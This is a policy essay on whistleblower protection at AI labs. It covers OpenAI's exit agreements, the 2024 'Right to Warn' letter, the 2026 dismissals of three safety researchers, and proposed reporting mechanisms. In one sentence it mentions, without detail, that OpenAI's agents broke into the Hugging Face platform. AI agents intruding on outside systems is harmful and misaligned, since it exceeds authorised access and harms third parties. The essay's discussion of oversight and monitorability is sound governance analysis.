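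Organisers can test whether an objection is an excuse by offering a version of the mechanism that removes the stated problem. If an executive objects to a market because of trade secrets, the organisers can limit it to people who already know them. If the objection is false alarms, they can score the forecasters to identify those who raise too many. If the executive says the matter is already settled, they can ask for a written account of who settled it, when and why, which should take about ten minutes to write if the claim is true. An executive who turns down every such offer is probably protecting some other interest.

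### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former AI governance researcher there, refused, even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should not have been in its documents. The company said it would release former employees from the agreements, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*.

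On 4 June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduced. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies for four things:

- No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it.
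- An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- Freedom for staff to discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI answered that rigorous debate was crucial and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a board safety committee. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, credited the company with changing the exit agreements but said employees might still fear being fired and sued.

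In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said its policy had never barred such disclosures, and it published a whistleblowing policy that October. The letter's second request is now partly met, but OpenAI's 2026 policy doesn't give staff an independent expert organisation to report to. It also doesn't generally protect people who go public after everything else has failed.

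In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired that April, gave his account of the case, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that OpenAI protected its secrets poorly against espionage. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board, and he said the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. According to *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked a brainstorming document to outside researchers six months earlier. He said he was also told that the security memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. If his account is right, he was able to bypass management and take his concerns to the board, but he was punished for it.

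### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager who had co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

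OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). According to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the same statement described a significant breach of trust going beyond what the researchers had disclosed, denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. In it, OpenAI also agreed with them that AI models must remain monitorable, and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct,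 and did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face. It has not published what information the three mishandled or which rules they broke.

The researchers set out their side on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*) and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job, he said, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
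- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning monitorable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter explains that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, which the IT department failed to carry out. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

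Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. All three denied leaking to the press. They also mentioned rumours about a memo shared at board level, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them.

The researchers are parties to the dispute, and their best-known defenders are advocates. Koch and two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. This account matches what Korbak and Balesni say they were told, but not Wang's case, which concerned an email account. OpenAI has not confirmed the account for any of them.

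Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have shared information that OpenAI considered sensitive while honestly believing that their jobs allowed it. Finding a breach would not prove that it was OpenAI's motive. Suppose an investigator could find some broken information rule in the records of 60% of safety staff. A company looking for a pretext would then find one 60% of the time, so discovering a breach is only about 1.7 times as likely if the breach was the real reason as if it was a pretext. It would be more informative to know whether OpenAI had punished other employees for the same conduct, and whether a written rule forbade it at the time. An independent reviewer could read the files and publish just those two answers.

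### Where an evaluator falls

OpenAI's 2026 policy protects reports to public authorities such as regulators, the police and Congress, and lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. METR isn't a public authority, so whether an employee commits misconduct by talking to it depends on whether the disclosure was authorised. OpenAI clearly authorised Korbak to tell METR something when it made him the technical contact, but it is much less clear how much he could say or who could decide afterwards that he had said too much.

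The policy's ban on retaliation may not fill this gap. It protects people who raise concerns in good faith, but an engineer who answers an evaluator's factual questions may not be raising a concern. An evaluator may learn most from ordinary technical conversation, which neither the policy nor California's law clearly protects.

Colleagues have to act on what they can see, whichever account is right. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks she has a 0.5% chance of being dismissed if she tells an evaluator about a broken monitor. Her expected loss is $10,000. If three sudden dismissals raise her estimate to 5%, her expected loss rises to $100,000. She can't reduce that risk by following a rule that nobody has explained. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

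In July, before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to regulate AI and slow its development. That number is a crude measure of how freely staff spoke then. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would support the researchers' claim of a chilling effect, though some might decline because they had changed their minds.

### Resignations and cases at other labs

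David Robinson left OpenAI in the week before 3 October, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). He had earlier led transparency work on its safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), and the writing of safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that finding problems after release and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He also complained that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening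 its safety practices. TechCrunch covered the resignation and reported no connection with the dismissals.

Robinson's job was to turn engineers' findings into documents, so he probably didn't lack information or ways to pass it on. He objected to how the company used the information. A better hotline would not have addressed that objection, but a rule requiring the company to stop a launch over some findings might have.

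Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon also resigned publicly, in September 2026, and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards self-improving systems. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reports that Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone in the next decade at under 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks. In November Mills still described Hubinger as the company's alignment lead, so he kept his job after criticising the company in public. But he had only shared an opinion, so his case doesn't show how Anthropic would treat someone who disclosed a confidential test result outside the company without permission.

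In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who had criticised its treatment of Gebru. The company said she had broken its security policies by moving confidential documents out of its systems.

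Companies gave mishandling information as a reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner, Mitchell and the three OpenAI researchers. Critics may in fact share more than they should because they want others to see the evidence. The rules may also be so broad that a company can find a violation whenever it looks for one. A lab could test the second explanation by auditing a random sample of staff who have never complained.

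After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, published a critical memoir, the company enforced an arbitration clause that barred her from promoting it, Transformer reported.

### How often employers retaliate

No study has measured retaliation at AI labs, and estimates from other workplaces vary widely. A non-profit now called the Ethics & Compliance Initiative found in 2013 that 21% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. Its figure for 2020 was 79%. The true rate is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled in seven years, so changes in the survey's methods probably explain much of the rise.

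Whistleblowers whose names become known seem to fare worse. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the publicly named employees who had revealed a fraud, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. They had exposed some of the biggest scandals of the time, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to an engineer who reports a broken monitor through a hotline.

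*Blowing the Whistle* (US Merit Systems Protection Board, 2011) reported on a survey of federal employees, who have more job security than AI engineers. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. This figure relies on the employees' own accounts.

Fear of losing income seems to keep people quiet. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that workers filed more complaints about workplace safety when American states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the income lost with a job. An engineer with millions of dollars in unvested shares has far more to lose than unemployment benefits could replace, so a lab would need other ways to reduce her risk.

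There is less evidence on how punishing one person affects colleagues. For *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007), Detert and Edmondson interviewed nearly 200 people at a high-technology company, and about half felt that speaking up was unsafe. Many relied on vague impressions, including stories of people who had taken a public stand and were soon gone from the company. If such stories can silence people, a dismissal for unclear reasons is likely to do so too, even if the employer had good grounds.

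But in the federal survey, whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to people than the fear of unpleasant consequences. A meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) found that features of the situation were better predictors of what people said they would do than of what they did. Surveys taken soon after a dismissal may therefore exaggerate how many people will stay silent when they see something serious.

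### Which obstacles each mechanism meets

| Mechanism | What it avoids | What it runs into | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal market | Managers can't soften a price, and nobody signs a warning | A visible price embarrasses executives and may be inside information | Senior managers, who closed or restricted four such markets |
| Survey or scored forecasts | One person's answer is hard to single out | The people under assessment may write the questions | Whoever commissions the survey |
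| Confidential reports to an outside body | The recipient has no stake in the launch | Security staff may treat a report as a leak | Executives, by refusing permission |
| Company hotline | The reporter's own managers need not know who she is | The recipients work for the executives | Compliance, by closing the case |
| Signed dissent | Leaders can't ignore it silently | Everyone involved knows the dissenter's name | Leaders, by rejecting it in writing |
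| Embedded evaluator | The evaluator signs the criticism | Staff may not know what they can share | Executives, by ending the contract |

Most of these mechanisms deal reasonably well with a timid middle manager, but a determined chief executive can block them because the company runs, pays for or must permit each one. The main exception is reporting to a state attorney general, which mostly covers broken laws and catastrophic dangers.

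Leaders can usually stop one mechanism quietly, but stopping two is harder if different people control them. For example, if executives close a prediction market after its price on whether a monitor works falls to 20%, an embedded evaluator can ask why, and METR's terms at Anthropic let it publish the question. The evaluator needs to have seen the price before the market closed, so the lab should give evaluators access to the market from the first day.

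Hiding the source of a warning can also make it easier to dismiss. A manager who dislikes a prediction market's price can blame uninformed traders, whereas an engineer who signs a dissent can explain her evidence and answer objections. A lab could use the market to detect a problem, then have the evaluator ask around for someone willing to present the evidence under their own name.

### Reports straight to the board

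Employees who report safety concerns directly to the board bypass the people with the most to lose from a delay. Direct reporting also gives directors a legal reason to act, because a logged warning is hard to deny later. The reports should go to a named director with a small staff to summarize them. If executives write the summary, they can soften the warning just as the managers below them could.

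Aschenbrenner's account suggests that the lab should also state in writing that employees may send safety documents to the board without permission, and that managers may not discipline anyone for doing so. A director can then decide who else may see a document. This adds little risk of leaks, since directors must already keep the company's information confidential.

Boards can also fail even when they have good information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. An outside law firm's review concluded that a breakdown in trust had led to his removal, not concerns about product safety. Whatever its reasons, the board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but its decision lasted less than a week. Smaller powers may be easier to use. Employees have much less to accept when a committee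 delays one release by two weeks, as it has done before, than when it dismisses their chief executive.

### Budgets and published figures

Executives can weaken a safety team by cutting its resources or reorganising it, without punishing anyone. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern of Meta, Google and Twitter hiring idealistic staff to build safeguards, gradually cutting their funding, and reorganising the team after some of them spoke out. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received that share.

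A promise of funding is worth little if the people who make it can later withhold the money. A lab could instead pay an evaluator several years' fees in advance, or let a board committee hold the safety team's computing budget. Executives could still cut that budget, but they would have to ask the committee first. Some mechanisms can be funded with small sums. Google, for example, spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes for its internal prediction market.

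A lab could publish how many safety concerns it received in a year, how long a substantive answer typically took, how many concerns reached the board and how many changed a decision. Employees would then see whether anyone acts on reports. The lab should not reward managers for receiving few reports, because managers could achieve that by discouraging them.

Retaliation is harder to measure because a single lab has too few cases. Suppose 20 people at one lab raise safety concerns and four of them leave within a year, compared with 12% of all staff. At that rate, 2.4 departures would be expected, and chance alone would produce four or more about 21% of the time. If five labs pooled their figures and found 20 departures among 100 such people, chance alone would produce 20 or more only about 1.5% of the time. An industry body could publish the combined figure without identifying anyone. The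 body would still need exit interviews to identify retaliation, because some people leave over the risks themselves, as Coxon did.

### Rules fixed before bad news arrives

Executives can agree to rules more easily before they know whom the rules will hurt. Before a prediction market opens, for example, a lab could decide that only the board may close it, that the board must record its reasons for doing so, and that existing questions will still run to their end. A manager who wants to close the market because of one bad forecast would then have to persuade directors who have seen that forecast.

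Contact with evaluators needs similar rules. The lab could list what staff may never share, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and let designated contacts share everything else. For doubtful cases, it could name someone who must answer within a day, and contacts could share the information if they get no answer by then. If the lab later restricts what contacts may share, the change should apply only to future conversations. The list would protect secrets as well as employees, because an engineer who knew the limits could not claim to have misunderstood them.

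Before a lab fires anyone who has raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator in the past year, a board committee could review the evidence and confirm that the company has treated similar conduct the same way. The employee would get the allegation in writing and a few days to respond. In urgent cases, the lab could suspend the employee's access immediately but continue their pay and share vesting. Continued pay would probably also delay the start of a foreign engineer's 60-day immigration grace period, which normally runs from the last day for which the employer pays a salary.

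Labs can rewrite their own rules, and four have already weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A lab could make its protections for employees who raise safety concerns harder to undo by writing them into employment contracts, which it can't change for existing staff as easily as a policy. An engineer whose contract guaranteed a written reason for her dismissal and continued vesting during an appeal could enforce both in court without having to prove the company's motive for firing her.
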